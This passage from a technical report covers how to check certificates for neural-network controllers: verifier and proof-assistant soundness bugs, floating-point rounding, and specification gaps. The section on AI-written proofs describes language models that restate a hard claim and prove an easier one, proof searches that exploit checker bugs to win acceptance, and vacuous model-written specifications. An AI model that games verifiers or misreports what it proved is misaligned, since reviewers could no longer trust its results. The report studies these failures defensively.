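The same word describes a running program in the Dafny case but only the theory behind a program in the Rocq case. Neither result is stronger in every respect, because Murray's Rocq theorem allows for rounding in the network and the Dafny theorem does not.

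### Faults in verifiers and certifiers

*SoundnessBench* (2024) can catch false UNSAT verdicts because its networks contain hidden violations. It includes 26 networks trained to give wrong results at 206 chosen points and correct, stable results almost everywhere else. The benchmark exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

The α,β-CROWN team, whose tool was among the three, also proposed a version of the benchmark for the 2025 contest. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), every problem in that version has a violation. Marabou's result is a good reason to ask for its certificates.

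An unverified certifier can also be wrong. Tobler and colleagues found three faults in an earlier robustness certifier by Klas Leino and co-authors. One came from a common precaution against dividing by zero, in which the program added 10⁻⁹ to a vector's length before dividing by it. When a layer's weights were very small, 10⁻⁹ was larger than the length, and the program underestimated the Lipschitz constant.

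To show the consequence, Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary digit classifier, then repeatedly halved the weights in its second-to-last layer and doubled those in the last. These changes cancel out, so the network behaved as before. The certifier then reported that 9,842 of 10,000 test images were correctly classified and robust to changes within a distance of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found misleading inputs within that distance for 8,682 of those images.

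The second fault was in comparing scores. If all of a network's scores were equal, the program certified the output as robust at any distance, although the smallest input change could alter the result. The third was rounding, which could turn a small Lipschitz constant into 0. The Dafny proof rules out all three faults in the certifier's code. The first two would have been hard to find by testing on normal networks.

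### Faults in proof assistants

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers. He produced it with AI assistance, and it exploited a bug in Lean's kernel. According to the developers' account, quoted by the forum user skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the kernel dropped some parameters of a certain kind of nested data type before checking them. A program could hide an ill-formed expression in those parameters and obtain a proof of "False", from which every claim follows.

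Kiran Gopinathan reduced the example to a short proof of "False" and reported it on 28 July. The developers pushed a fix an hour later and released it in version 4.32.2 the same day (Lean, 2026). Lean's normal input route catches the bad expression, so an author would have to send the declaration straight to the kernel to trigger the bug. An honest author is therefore unlikely to trigger it.

The false disproof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent Lean proof checker written in another programming language. Nanoda examined the place that Lean's kernel skipped, but the hidden expression exploited an unrelated bug in nanoda. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* says that researchers have found soundness bugs in many proof assistants, including Isabelle, and that another could turn up tomorrow.

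Several other faults became known the same summer. Lean (2026) credits Patrick Hulin and the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol with finding the first in the table below, and the notes for Lean 4.33.1 describe the second. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) reports a bug outside the kernel. For Rocq, the sources are VulnCheck's *rocq prover before guard checker accepts non terminating fixpoint*, Red Hat (2026) and VulnCheck's *coq and rocq prover print assumptions omits unsafe universe checking*.

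| Fault | Consequence | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Lean: kernel bug found with GPT-5.6 Sol | A malicious program inside Lean's process could get any theorem accepted | 4.32.1, 22 July 2026 |
| Lean: kernel skipped a check during type inference | A proof of "False", which nanoda also accepted | 4.33.1 |
| Lean: string-slicing function, outside the kernel | Lean marked a meaningless proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as correct | 4.34.0-rc1, by 9 September 2026 |
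| Rocq: test for endless recursion, faulty since Coq 8.20 | A proof of "False" with an empty list of axioms | 9.2.0 |
| Rocq: a consistency check stays off after the module that disabled it | A proof of "False" | None listed on 24 August 2026 |
| Rocq: the axiom list omits one kind of unsafe step | A false proof can pass an audit of its axioms | Unfixed, but the separate checker coqchk rejects the file |

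The bugs in the last three rows affect the audit itself. Murray used Rocq's command `Print Assumptions` to confirm that his theorems depend only on the sixteen axioms he lists. In two of these cases, the command would report nothing suspicious about a false proof. The recursion bug also affects the version he used, 8.20.1. None of this points to an error in his proof, but a recipient has reason to rerun it with a newer version and with coqchk. Rocq's developers make such checks easier by publishing a list of critical bugs going back to Coq 8.0.

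Most practical failures occur outside the kernel, although kernel faults attract attention because they could affect every theorem. *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) reviews nine years of HACL*, a cryptographic library that Firefox and Linux use. The library has 245,000 lines of verified source code and 1,800 lines of unverified C. Most of the bugs that users found were in those 1,800 lines, for instance in code for processors that the team hadn't tested. Twice, the specification was wrong, so the developers had proved the wrong thing and had to change both the code and the proofs. For a learned controller, the equivalent bugs would be in the exporter, the code that scales sensor readings, or the specification.

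### When AI systems write the proofs

The small-checker principle suits AI-written proofs well. A language model whose proofs are wrong nine times out of ten can still be useful, because the kernel rejects the bad proofs and nobody has to understand how the model found the good one.

Murray used Claude Code and ChatGPT throughout his work, from the first ideas to the Rocq proofs, the Python program and the text of the paper. He reviewed each step. In the Rocq development, he audited the definitions, axioms and main theorem statements to see whether they expressed the intended mathematics, and Rocq checked the proofs that connect them. The Python program had no such check, so he had to rely on comparison and auditing there.

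A human needs to read those statements because a model can replace a hard claim with an easier one. *Bugs in LLM generated proofs* (Jones, 2026), a message to a mailing list on system safety, describes models that restate a problem and prove the new version without ever showing that it is equivalent to the original. The kernel accepts the proof because it is a correct proof of the new version.

Suppose a model writes the domain of the two-neuron controller as "x1 ≥ 1 and x1 ≤ 0". No number meets both conditions, so the theorem "for every permitted input, y < 1.5" is true and says nothing about the controller. The list of axioms looks perfectly normal. A recipient can catch this mistake in two ways:

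- Ask for one concrete input that satisfies all the assumptions.
- Ask the supplier to certify a claim that is known to be false, such as y < 0.9. The controller returns 1 at (0, 1), so an accepted certificate for 0.9 proves that something is wrong.

Passing these tests doesn't show that the statement is right, so they supplement the reading rather than replace it.

AI systems also make kernel bugs a greater concern. A bug that people would almost never trigger by accident matters less when proof producers make only honest mistakes. But a system that generates proofs until the checker accepts one may find such a bug because exploiting it leads to acceptance, whether or not anyone intended that. Kumar believes that his Collatz proof exploited a recent nanoda bug by coincidence, but he can't rule out that the model had seen the bug report. AI systems can also help defenders find bugs, as researchers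 have done with GPT-5.6 models.

For proofs from untrusted sources, Lean's developers recommend comparator, a tool that checks an exported copy of the proof outside the process that built it. It would have stopped the bug Hulin found, but not the Collatz one. According to the notes for Lean 4.33.0, some of the faults survive the export, and users then need an external checker as well.

### Is a machine check a proof?

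In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to trust a proof because colleagues read it, explain it to others, simplify it and use its result elsewhere, finding errors along the way. De Millo and his co-authors held that nobody does this with proofs about programs, because they are long and dull. They described a programmer who feeds 300 lines of code to a verifier and returns hours later to find a 20,000-line proof and the message "VERIFIED". They thought this message gave the programmer little reason for confidence.

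Edsger Dijkstra dismissed an earlier version of the paper as "a political pamphlet from the middle ages". Leslie Lamport replied that whether a theorem follows from its axioms isn't settled by a vote. Lamport was right, but De Millo and his co-authors were asking a different question, which was what entitles people to believe that a derivation exists when none of them has read it.

Philosophers had a similar debate about the four-colour theorem, which Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in 1976 with a long computer calculation. Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that such a proof rests partly on an experiment, namely running a program. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied that long calculations by hand also depend on the assumption that nobody made a mistake.

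A reader can add up the two sums for the two-neuron controller and then has a proof they have checked themselves. Nobody will work through a large proof tree for an ACAS Xu network. In that case, the checker's acceptance is strong evidence that a correct derivation exists, and how strong that evidence is depends on the trusted base.

Andrea Asperti, Herman Geuvers and Raja Natarajan returned to the dispute in 2009. They accepted that proof is a social activity and argued that formal verification can support it. Certificates fit this view. Nobody needs to read each certificate, but it is worth many people's time to examine the checker, its soundness theorem and its axioms, because they are short compared with the proofs they handle and are used for every network. The 1979 objection still applies to the specification, which is new for each controller and may have only one or two readers.

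Checking a certificate with a second, independent program helps protect against bugs in the first. If each checker would accept a given false certificate with a probability of 1 in 1,000, and their failures are unrelated, both accept it with a probability of 1 in a million. In practice, failures are often related. A third Lean checker, lean4lean, also had the Collatz bug because its developers had carried over that part of the official kernel. Two checkers that read the same mistranslated network will also make the same error. A producer that looks for a proof both programs accept can find one that exploits a different bug in each, as in the Collatz case. That still takes two working bugs instead of one, provided the recipient keeps both checkers up to date.

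People also had good reason to doubt the Collatz result before anyone found the bug, since mathematicians had tried to settle the conjecture for decades. A false certificate that a steering command stays below some limit would surprise nobody, so people wouldn't have the same reason to doubt it.

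## Real-number proofs and floating-point controllers

Even if everything in the trusted base is correct, an accepted certificate usually describes a network that computes with exact real numbers. The deployed controller stores numbers with limited digits and rounds after almost every operation. Marabou's proof trees, for example, show that no real numbers satisfy both the network's equations and the conditions for a violation, but a rounded output doesn't satisfy those equations exactly. Murray lists α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NNV among the verifiers that assume the network uses exact arithmetic.

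### How the order of additions changes the result

A floating-point number is an integer with a limited number of binary digits, multiplied by a power of 2. Double precision allows 53 digits, single precision (the usual format for neural networks) allows 24, and half precision allows 11.

Double precision can store every whole number up to 2⁵³, which is about 9 × 10¹⁵, but just above that it can store only every second one. The sum 2⁵³ + 1 lies halfway between two stored numbers, and the standard rounding rule returns 2⁵³. Therefore

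(2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ = 0, but (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 = 1.

In exact arithmetic both results are 1. In single precision the same thing happens at 2²⁴, about 17 million.

Every neuron adds up many products, and the formula for a network doesn't specify the order of addition. A simple program on one processor core adds from left to right. A graphics processor splits a long sum among many parallel threads and then combines their partial sums. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, list the hardware, the memory size, the software library and the number of inputs processed together among the factors that determine the order. If each thread adds its part to a shared total as soon as it finishes, the order also depends on timing, and the same input can give slightly different outputs in two runs.

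### Soundness for the exact network and for the deployed one

Szász and colleagues call a verifier *theoretically sound* if its bounds always contain the exact output. It is *practically sound* if its bounds contain every output the deployed network can return in its environment. The environment includes the number format, the rounding rule and every order of operations that may occur, so a single input can have several possible outputs.

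Many verifiers compute in floating point and account for their own rounding by rounding the lower limit down and the upper limit up after each step, so the final interval contains the exact value. Szász and colleagues prove that the interval also contains the deployed network's value if the verifier and the network use the same order of operations and the same number format. The proof follows the calculation step by step. For example, if two numbers lie within their limits, their rounded sum can't be below the sum of the lower limits rounded down, or above the sum of the upper limits rounded up.

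This guarantee doesn't extend to a different order. Suppose a neuron adds 1, 1 and 2⁵³ in double precision.

- The verifier computes (1 + 1) + 2⁵³. Every step is exact, so its interval contains only 2⁵³ + 2.
- The deployed network computes (2⁵³ + 1) + 1. It rounds down twice and returns 2⁵³.

The verifier's interval is correct for the exact sum but does not contain the deployed result. CROWN's linear bounds don't help, because for a sum of constants they reduce to the same interval calculation.

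A verifier might instead look for the order that gives the most extreme result, but simple rules don't find it. For example, starting with the largest number doesn't always give the lowest sum. With 2⁵³, 1.25, 1.25 and 1.25, adding the largest first gives 2⁵³ + 6, while adding the smallest first gives 2⁵³ + 4. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the extreme order is NP-hard in general. They tested eight published verifiers on networks built for the purpose, and none was practically sound.

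A verifier doesn't need the exact range of outputs, though, only a limit on the error. Such a limit is easy to compute. In a sum of n numbers, each number takes part in at most n − 1 additions, and each addition changes the result by a factor between 1 − u and 1 + u, where u is 2⁻⁵³ in double precision. In any order, the rounded sum therefore differs from the exact one by at most

((1 + u)ⁿ⁻¹ − 1) · (|x1| + … + |xn|).

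For 1, 1 and 2⁵³ this comes to slightly more than 2, which is just enough to cover the deployed result.

The same kind of error calculation works for the two-neuron controller. In single precision, u is 2⁻²⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻⁸. Doubling a number and applying a ReLU cause no rounding error. Rounding z1, which is at most 3, adds an error of at most 3u. Rounding z2 adds at most u, which becomes 2u when the controller doubles f2, and rounding the last subtraction adds at most 3u. The total is about 8u, or 5 × 10⁻⁷. Since the exact command is at most 1, the deployed command stays below 1.000001, within the certified limit of 1.5. The certificate doesn't contain this calculation, so someone has to add it.

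### Lipschitz certification

For larger networks, Murray starts from the Lipschitz certifiers described earlier. They certify a choice within a radius ε if its *margin* m, the lead of its score over another one, satisfies

m > L · ε,

for every other score, where L is the Lipschitz constant for that margin.

Tobler and colleagues derive L from the network's layers:

- Multiplying by a weight matrix M can stretch the distance between two inputs by at most the operator norm of M.
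- A ReLU never increases a distance, because |ReLU(a) − ReLU(b)| ≤ |a − b|.
- The margin is the difference between two outputs, so the last layer can stretch a distance by at most the length of the difference between their two rows of weights.

L is the product of these factors. If two hidden layers have norms 2 and 1.5 and the last layer contributes 0.5, then L = 1.5. The product is usually an overestimate, because it assumes that the worst stretch in each layer affects the same pair of inputs. But a program needs to compute L only once per network, and each check afterwards takes milliseconds.

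The norms themselves have to be approximated. The common *power method* approaches the norm from below, which is unsafe because too small a norm makes the network look less sensitive than it is. *Gram iteration* approaches it from above. It repeatedly replaces the matrix with its transpose times itself, which squares the operator norm each time. It then takes the Frobenius norm of the result, which is the square root of the sum of all squared entries and is never smaller than the operator norm, and undoes the squaring by taking the corresponding root. For a matrix with 3 and 4 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the operator norm is 4. The estimate is 5 before iterating, 4.28 after one iteration and 4.05 after two.

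The certifier's own rounding could make this calculation wrong. Tobler and colleagues avoid rounding by using exact fractions, which takes tens of hours for their largest network. Murray runs the slow matrix products in double precision and adds a proven bound on their rounding error, which reduces the time to 19.5 seconds.

### A separate term for the network's rounding

A rounded network has no useful Lipschitz constant, because rounding can move its output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Take the function x + 1, whose exact constant is 1. In single precision, the input 2⁻²⁴ gives 1, and the next larger stored input gives 1 + 2⁻²³. The inputs differ by 2⁻⁴⁷ and the outputs by 2⁻²³, so the output changes about 17 million times as much as the input. (A format stores only finitely many numbers, so some constant always exists, but one of this size would certify almost nothing.)

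Murray therefore keeps the constant L of the exact network and separately limits how far the rounded margin can be from the exact one. The condition becomes

computed margin − L · ε − E₁ − E₂ > 0,

where E₁ limits the error at the certified input x and E₂ limits it at every input within ε of x. Both are necessary because L applies only to exact margins. The proof has to go from the computed margin at x to the exact one, from there to the exact margin at a nearby input, and then back to a computed one.

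Suppose a controller scores "brake" and "coast", and in some state "brake" leads by a computed margin of 0.5. Let L be 4 and ε be 0.12, so the exact margin can fall by up to Lε = 0.48 in a nearby state, and let the rounding error in a computed margin be at most 0.015. The check for the exact network passes because 0.5 > 0.48. But with rounding error, the exact margin could be as low as 0.485. It could then fall to 0.005 in a nearby state, where rounding could make the computed margin −0.01 and the deployed controller would coast. The stricter condition gives 0.5 − 0.48 − 0.015 − 0.015 = −0.01, so the certifier rejects the state. If the rounding error were at most 0.001, the result would be 0.018 and the certifier would accept it.

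The limits E₁ and E₂ come from a calculation that goes through the network layer by layer. Let D be a limit on the distance between a layer's rounded outputs and its exact ones. The next layer stretches this deviation and adds new rounding errors, so

new D = α · D + β.

Here α is slightly more than the layer's operator norm. Without bias terms, β is roughly (n + 1) · u · A · r, where n is the number of inputs to the layer, A is the operator norm of the matrix of the weights' absolute values, and r is an upper bound on the length of the layer's input vector. With n = 128, A = 5 and r = 10, β is about 0.0004 in single precision and about 3.2 in half precision, and the following layers may enlarge it. A separate check at each layer rules out numbers too large for the format, because these error bounds don't hold after an overflow.

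### False certificates in ordinary networks

Kai Jia and Martin Rinard had already shown that rounding can cause false certificates from complete verifiers, whose analysis leaves no slack. Lipschitz certification leaves a lot of slack because L is an overestimate, and that slack might have absorbed the rounding errors. Murray tested this on three single-precision image classifiers, using Tobler and colleagues' certifier, whose own calculations are exact and verified.

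One search started from test images and moved towards the boundary where the classification changes. For each network, it found 30 cases in which the certifier accepted an input although the rounded network classified a nearby input differently. The certified radii were between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. They varied with the precision of the number format, ranging from about 4 × 10⁻⁴ to 9 × 10⁻³ in half precision and from 10⁻¹⁶ to 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ in double precision. Murray's new certifier rejected all of these false certificates.

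These radii are much too small to matter for image recognition, where the standard radii for these networks are 0.141 to 0.3. Another search checked the test images at the standard radii and found no false certificates. This doesn't prove that none exist, but we should expect very few, because rounding errors in these networks are tiny and most certified images pass the check by a wide margin. However, someone can deliberately alter a network's weights to produce false certificates at the standard radii too. The exact check can't detect this because it doesn't measure the rounding error.

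### The cost in certified accuracy

A stricter condition certifies fewer inputs. Murray measured the percentage of test examples that a network classified correctly and the certifier accepted. All the networks ran in single precision. HIGGS is a physics dataset with 28 measurements per example, and the EMNIST datasets contain handwritten characters.

| Dataset | Exact network assumed | Rounding included, worst-case limits | Rounding included, with measurements |
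|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |
| HIGGS | 62.69% | 59.13% | 61.97% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.37% | 74.54% | 75.01% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.25% | 68.33% | 70.06% |

The last column uses a second run of the network in double precision, which engineers can do before deployment. The distance between the single- and double-precision results at an input, plus a very small bound on the double-precision error, replaces the worst-case deviation at that input. The run also shows the actual size of the numbers inside the network, which is often much smaller than the worst-case r.

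Under the worst-case limits, the CIFAR-10 network loses more than half of its certified accuracy, while the 62-class EMNIST network loses less than one percentage point. The two networks have the same hidden layers, so the difference comes from their inputs rather than their size. Rounding errors grow with the length of the input vector, while the term L · ε grows with the radius. For CIFAR-10, the input is about 207 times as long as the radius, and the rounding term is on average slightly larger than L · ε. For EMNIST, the input is about 35 times as long as the radius, and the rounding term is 8% of L · ε.

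Width has a smaller effect. When Murray widened the hidden layers of the HIGGS network from 128 to 1,024 neurons, the share of certified examples lost to rounding rose from 0.42 to 5.93 percentage points. Measurements recovered about four fifths of the loss. A controller that takes only a few inputs probably resembles the narrow HIGGS network more than the CIFAR-10 one, so accounting for rounding should weaken its certificate only slightly.

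### Comparison with ERAN

ERAN, a verifier from ETH Zürich, is the only other public tool Murray knows of that covers rounding for networks of this size. Its single-precision mode verified almost nothing on four of the five networks tested. Murray therefore changed it to calculate in double precision and allow for only part of the network's rounding, which favours ERAN.

| Dataset | ERAN, exact network assumed | ERAN, rounding partly included | Share ERAN keeps | Share Murray's certifier keeps |
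|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.09% | 96.73% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| Fashion MNIST | 49.43% | 17.49% | 35.4% | 99.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 41.26% | 3.00% | 7.3% | 76.6% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 74.46% | 52.13% | 70.0% | 99.5% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 54.54% | 0.69% | 1.3% | 98.3% |

To allow for rounding, ERAN widens its bounds for every product in its analysis, and these allowances build up through the layers. Murray's method subtracts a single total allowance from the margin. It took 2 to 16 milliseconds per input on a laptop, compared with 92 to 547 for ERAN on a graphics card. The developer of one of the two tools made the comparison, and the tools certify regions of different shapes. ERAN's region is smaller, which again favours ERAN. On MNIST, ERAN certifies more even with its rounding allowance.

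In double precision, rounding invalidated none of either tool's certificates. Running a controller with a few thousand weights in double precision may therefore be the simplest remedy, if the onboard processor supports it. The supplier still needs a theorem that accounts for rounding, because false certificates exist in double precision too.

### Other ways to cover the deployed network

If the deployed program always adds in the same order, a verifier can compute its intervals in that order too. Szász and colleagues expect this to give practical soundness, provided the verifier also follows the program's number format and rounding rule. The engineers then have to keep the order fixed, because a new library version, a compiler setting that permits reordering or a move to a different processor can invalidate the result. Keeping the order fixed is easier for a small controller on a single processor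 core than for an image network on a graphics card.

A fixed-point network stores every value as a multiple of one step, such as 1/256. Adding these values is integer addition, so the order doesn't affect the result as long as no intermediate sum is too large to store. Rounding a product to the nearest step changes it by at most 1/512, however large the product is, so a neuron that rounds each of its 50 products has an error of at most 50/512, or about 0.1. Szász and colleagues mention this approach as a route to practically sound verification but don't test it. Engineers need to know the range of every value in advance, and the certificate has to cover the converted network, because conversion also changes the weights.

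A proof can also describe the exact bits that each operation returns. *TorchLean* defines a network once, as a graph of operations, and can interpret that graph over real numbers or 32-bit floats. A theorem about the 32-bit interpretation accounts for every rounding step. It applies to the deployed controller only if the controller's software returns the same bits, and *TorchLean* doesn't verify the GPU programs it calls.

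Other tools translate the network into a C program and check that program, including its floating-point arithmetic. Murray reports that these tools are still limited to small networks. One benchmark includes networks with up to 170,000 parameters, and the tools solve few of its problems. An ACAS Xu network has only about 13,000 parameters, so the approach may be more practical for controllers than for image networks.

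### What to ask the supplier

A recipient should ask which number format, order of operations, library and hardware the deployed controller uses, and which of these the theorem covers. The table shows the answers for Murray's theorem.

| Question | What the theorem covers |
|---|---|
| Number format | Any standard format with rounding to the nearest number. In half precision, the certifier accepted no inputs at all. |
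| Order of operations | Any order in the proof on paper, but only one sequential order in the proof that Rocq checked. |
| Library | Libraries that round each operation separately and keep extremely small numbers. An extension on paper covers those that replace such numbers with 0. |
| Hardware | Processors that follow these rules. Hardware-specific routines, operations that combine several steps, and low-precision accelerators are left for future work. |

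In his experiments, Murray found that TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, replaces extremely small single-precision results with 0 and offers no supported way to turn this off. He therefore ran the networks one operation at a time in numpy, a Python numerical library. His main theorem covers that version of each network. Covering the same weights run in TensorFlow requires the theorem's extension. The program that applies the theorem is itself unverified.

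If the theorem covers none of these items, it applies only to the exact network. The recipient can ask for a bound on the difference between the exact and rounded commands and compare it with the certificate's margin. The lane-keeping vehicle moves by half its command, so an error of e in the command shifts its next position by e/2. With disturbances up to 0.1, the next position is at most 0.6 and the invariant set ends at 1, so the proof can tolerate command errors up to 0.8. With disturbances up to 0.5, the exact proof still holds but has no margin, so any rounding error in the wrong direction could take the vehicle out of the set.

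## Comparing the theorem with the requirement and the physical system

A certificate can account for every rounding error and still be about the wrong quantity. The crosswind car that Daggitt and colleagues verified has to stay on a road 6 metres wide, but the questions that went to the verifier mention neither a road nor metres. One of them asks whether the network has inputs x0 and x1, both between 0.09375 and 0.90625, and an output y0 for which

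16·x0 − 8·x1 + y0 ≤ 2.75.

Three claims connect this question to the road:

1. Any controller that meets a certain condition, stated in metres, keeps the car on the road.
2. Any network that meets the scaled version of the condition also meets the version in metres, once the program around it has converted its inputs and outputs.
3. This particular network meets the scaled version.

Proof assistants are good at establishing the first claim, and verifiers are good at establishing the third. Daggitt and colleagues call the lack of a practical way to establish the second the *embedding gap*. Engineers usually write separate specifications for training, the verifier and the system proof, and someone then has to judge whether they agree. The Vehicle tool generates all three from one specification written in metres. If a supplier didn't use such a tool, the recipient can translate the theorem back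 into physical units by hand, which is manageable for a controller with a few inputs.

### Translating the variables back into physical units

The recipient starts with a list of the theorem's variables. For each one, the list should give the physical quantity, its unit, which direction counts as positive, when the sensor measures it, and its place in the network's input.

| Variable | Physical quantity | Conversion |
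|---|---|---|
| x0 | Current sensor reading c, in metres from the centre of the road | c = 8·x0 − 4 |
| x1 | Previous sensor reading p, in metres | p = 8·x1 − 4 |
| y0 | Change in sideways velocity u | u = y0 |

With these conversions, 16·x0 is 2·c + 8 and 8·x1 is p + 4, so the inequality becomes u + 2·c − p ≤ −1.25. This is a violation of the lower limit in the condition that the Agda proof needs, so the query is correct for that limit. A second query covers the upper limit.

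The next step is to send a known situation through the whole chain, from the raw sensor reading to the command. Suppose the current reading, c, is 1 metre and the previous one, p, was 0. A network that follows the safe rule u = p − 2·c should return −2. If the on-board program passes the two readings in the wrong order, the network receives c = 0 and p = 1 and returns 1. The real value of u + 2·c − p is then 3, above the limit of 1.25. The certificate is still correct because it applies to the network file, which hasn't changed.

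A test with two equal readings would miss this mistake, and a test at the centre of the road would miss a scaling error. If the on-board program used a range of −5 to 5 metres instead of −4 to 4, a reading of 0 would still reach the network as 0.5, but every other offset would appear 20% smaller than it is. Each test situation should therefore give every input a different, nonzero value.

Besides rounding, *TorchLean* lists several other places where the checked network and the executed one can differ.

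| Place | Possible mismatch |
|---|---|
| Export | The export tool records one run of the program and misses a branch that this run didn't take. |
| Data layout | The program swaps two axes of the input, converts numbers to another type, or treats the edges of an image differently. |
| Operating mode | The network runs in training mode, in which some layers behave differently. |
| Preprocessing | The on-board software prepares the measurements in a different way from the one the proof assumes. |
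| Scope | The certificate covers only part of the computation that runs on board. |

Many of these mistakes cause no crash or error message, so the certificate and the program both appear correct. A practical check is to replay recorded sensor data through both the on-board software and the verified file, and compare the commands. Agreement on a thousand recordings is test evidence that the two match, so a careful report lists the match as an assumption of the theorem.

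### Domains that leave out real situations

The car's certificate covers readings up to 3.25 metres from the road's centre, although the road ends at 3 metres. The extra 0.25 metres allows for sensor error, since a car at 2.9 metres may get a reading of 3.15. If the domain stopped at 3 metres, no theorem would limit the command in this case, when the car is close to the edge.

Gaps are harder to see when they come from a combination of assumptions. The braking rule from the control envelope assumes that the car starts with enough room to stop, d ≥ v²/10. Suppose the supplier adds d ≤ 35 because the sensor can't detect obstacles more than 35 metres away. Both assumptions are reasonable, and many states satisfy them, such as 30 metres at 10 m/s. But both can hold only at speeds up to about 18.7 m/s. A car at 20 m/s needs 40 metres to stop, so it will hit an obstacle that it first detects at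 35 metres. The theorem remains true because it doesn't cover any state at that speed.

A domain can also be larger than necessary. Cordeiro and colleagues give the example of a yes/no input, stored as 0 or 1, that engineers usually describe to the verifier as any number between 0 and 1. An accepted certificate then covers more than it needs to, which is harmless. But the verifier may reject a safe network because it finds a violation at 0.97, a value the real input never takes. Checking 0 and 1 as separate cases avoids this, but ten such inputs give 1,024 combinations.

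### Claims that are true of nothing

A verifier searches for violations, so an engineer who uses the common file format for specifications has to negate the requirement by hand. The crosswind car violates its condition if u + 2·c − p is at most −1.25 *or* at least 1.25. If the engineer writes "and" instead of "or", no number satisfies both inequalities, so the verifier correctly returns UNSAT for every network, including one that steers the car off the road. The UNSAT result also has a valid certificate, because adding the two inequalities gives a contradiction without using the network.

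In *Fetzer*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Ladkin (2019) points out that if a specification is logically equivalent to "true", proving that a program meets the specification takes only one step. Ladkin uses this to refute the claim that program verification is impossible, but it also shows how little a successful verification can mean.

Automated checks don't catch every empty claim. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) used language models to write specifications and proofs for software that runs AI agents. They screened the results with three automatic tests, including one designed to detect specifications that were too weak. In one experiment, a safety condition applied to every entry in a record, but the formal model never added any entries. The condition was therefore true whatever the agent did, and the specification still passed all three tests.

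One example that satisfies all the assumptions shows only that the claim is not completely empty. To find gaps like the one above 18.7 m/s, the recipient needs an example of each kind of situation the requirement mentions, such as each speed range and each type of obstacle. If the verifier finds no violation in a deliberately bad controller, the specification is probably too weak.

A theorem can match the requirement exactly and still leave the system unsafe if the requirement is inadequate. The ACAS Xu property described at the beginning of this report forbids "clear of conflict" when an intruder approaches from directly ahead. A network that always advises a strong left turn satisfies this property, even if the intruder is turning to the same side. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson, whom the blogger egdaylight quotes, writes that virtually all accidents involving software come from unsafe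 requirements.

### Fetzer and Smith on proofs and machines

The philosopher James Fetzer (1988), in *Program verification*, argued that no proof can guarantee how a program will perform. His argument has three steps:

1. Proofs apply to logical structures, such as algorithms.
2. A program running on a computer is a physical process. It can overheat, lose power or suffer a memory error.
3. People can learn how a physical process behaves only through observation, which never gives the certainty of a proof.

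Fetzer concluded that program verification, understood as a completely reliable way to guarantee performance, isn't possible even in theory.

The usual reply accepts all three steps. A proof about a controller shows that the vehicle stays safe if the processor carries out the instructions correctly, the sensor error stays within its limit and the plant follows its equations. Fetzer is right that the proof doesn't establish these conditions, but engineers can test them, as they test the strength of steel before relying on a calculation about a bridge. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, makes the same point about security proofs, which usually assume that nobody can break the encryption. Every such assumption needs some justification, but it doesn't have to be a formal proof.

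The conditional is also useful after an accident. If a vehicle with a valid proof leaves its lane, at least one premise must have been false, so investigators have a finite list of premises to check. This only works if the list is complete, which is another reason to write down the trusted base.

Brian Cantwell Smith had made a different objection in his 1985 paper *The Limits of Correctness*. A program's designers work from a model of the world, and a correctness proof shows that the program meets a specification written in terms of that model. It doesn't show that the model fits the world, and Smith held that nobody has a general theory of how models relate to the world. One of his examples, also discussed in Ladkin's *Limiting Program Verification* (1996), is the American missile warning system that mistook a rising moon for a massive attack in 1960. A proof that the software raised an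 alarm for every radar pattern on a given list would still have been valid that day. In another incident, an operator mounted a training tape that simulated a Soviet attack, and the computer happened to go into service. The program may have processed the tape's data perfectly even though the attack wasn't real.

Fetzer's objection therefore concerns the computer, while Smith's concerns everything outside it. For a learned controller, Smith's is probably more serious. Processors carry out instructions correctly almost all the time, whereas every equation for a tyre on a wet road is an approximation. Testing can show that an equation is accurate to within a stated error under stated conditions. But people can test only the premises they have thought of, and the designers of the warning system evidently didn't consider the moon.

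### Testing the premises while the system runs

Some premises are easy to monitor. The proof for the lane-keeping vehicle assumes

next x = x + 0.5·u + d, with |d| ≤ 0.1.

After each step, a monitor can compute r = next x − x − 0.5·u from the measured positions and the command. With perfect measurements, r equals d. If each position reading may be wrong by up to 0.02 metres, r can differ from d by up to 0.04 metres.

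| Size of r | Conclusion about the premise \|d\| ≤ 0.1 |
|---|---|
| At most 0.06 | It held in this step. |
| Between 0.06 and 0.14 | The measurements can't settle it. |
| More than 0.14 | It failed in this step. |

The monitor can also use r to detect some errors in the equation itself. Suppose each command takes effect one step late, but the equation assumes no delay. A vehicle that starts at x = 1 gets no correction in the first step, and a disturbance of 0.1 moves it to 1.1. The equation predicted 0.5, so r is 0.6 and the monitor raises an alarm. ModelPlex, which derives a condition on actions from a control envelope, can also derive checks of this kind from a plant's equations.

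When a premise fails, the recipient loses only the conclusions that depend on it. If a gust of 0.6 pushes the vehicle to 1.1, the certificate for the set |x| ≤ 1 no longer applies, but the one for the larger set |x| ≤ 2 still does. If the next disturbance is again at most 0.1, the vehicle returns to 0.65 or less, and the first certificate applies again because an invariant doesn't depend on how the system reached its present state. A supplier who expects occasional gusts can therefore prepare several certificates, each with weaker assumptions and a larger set than the last.

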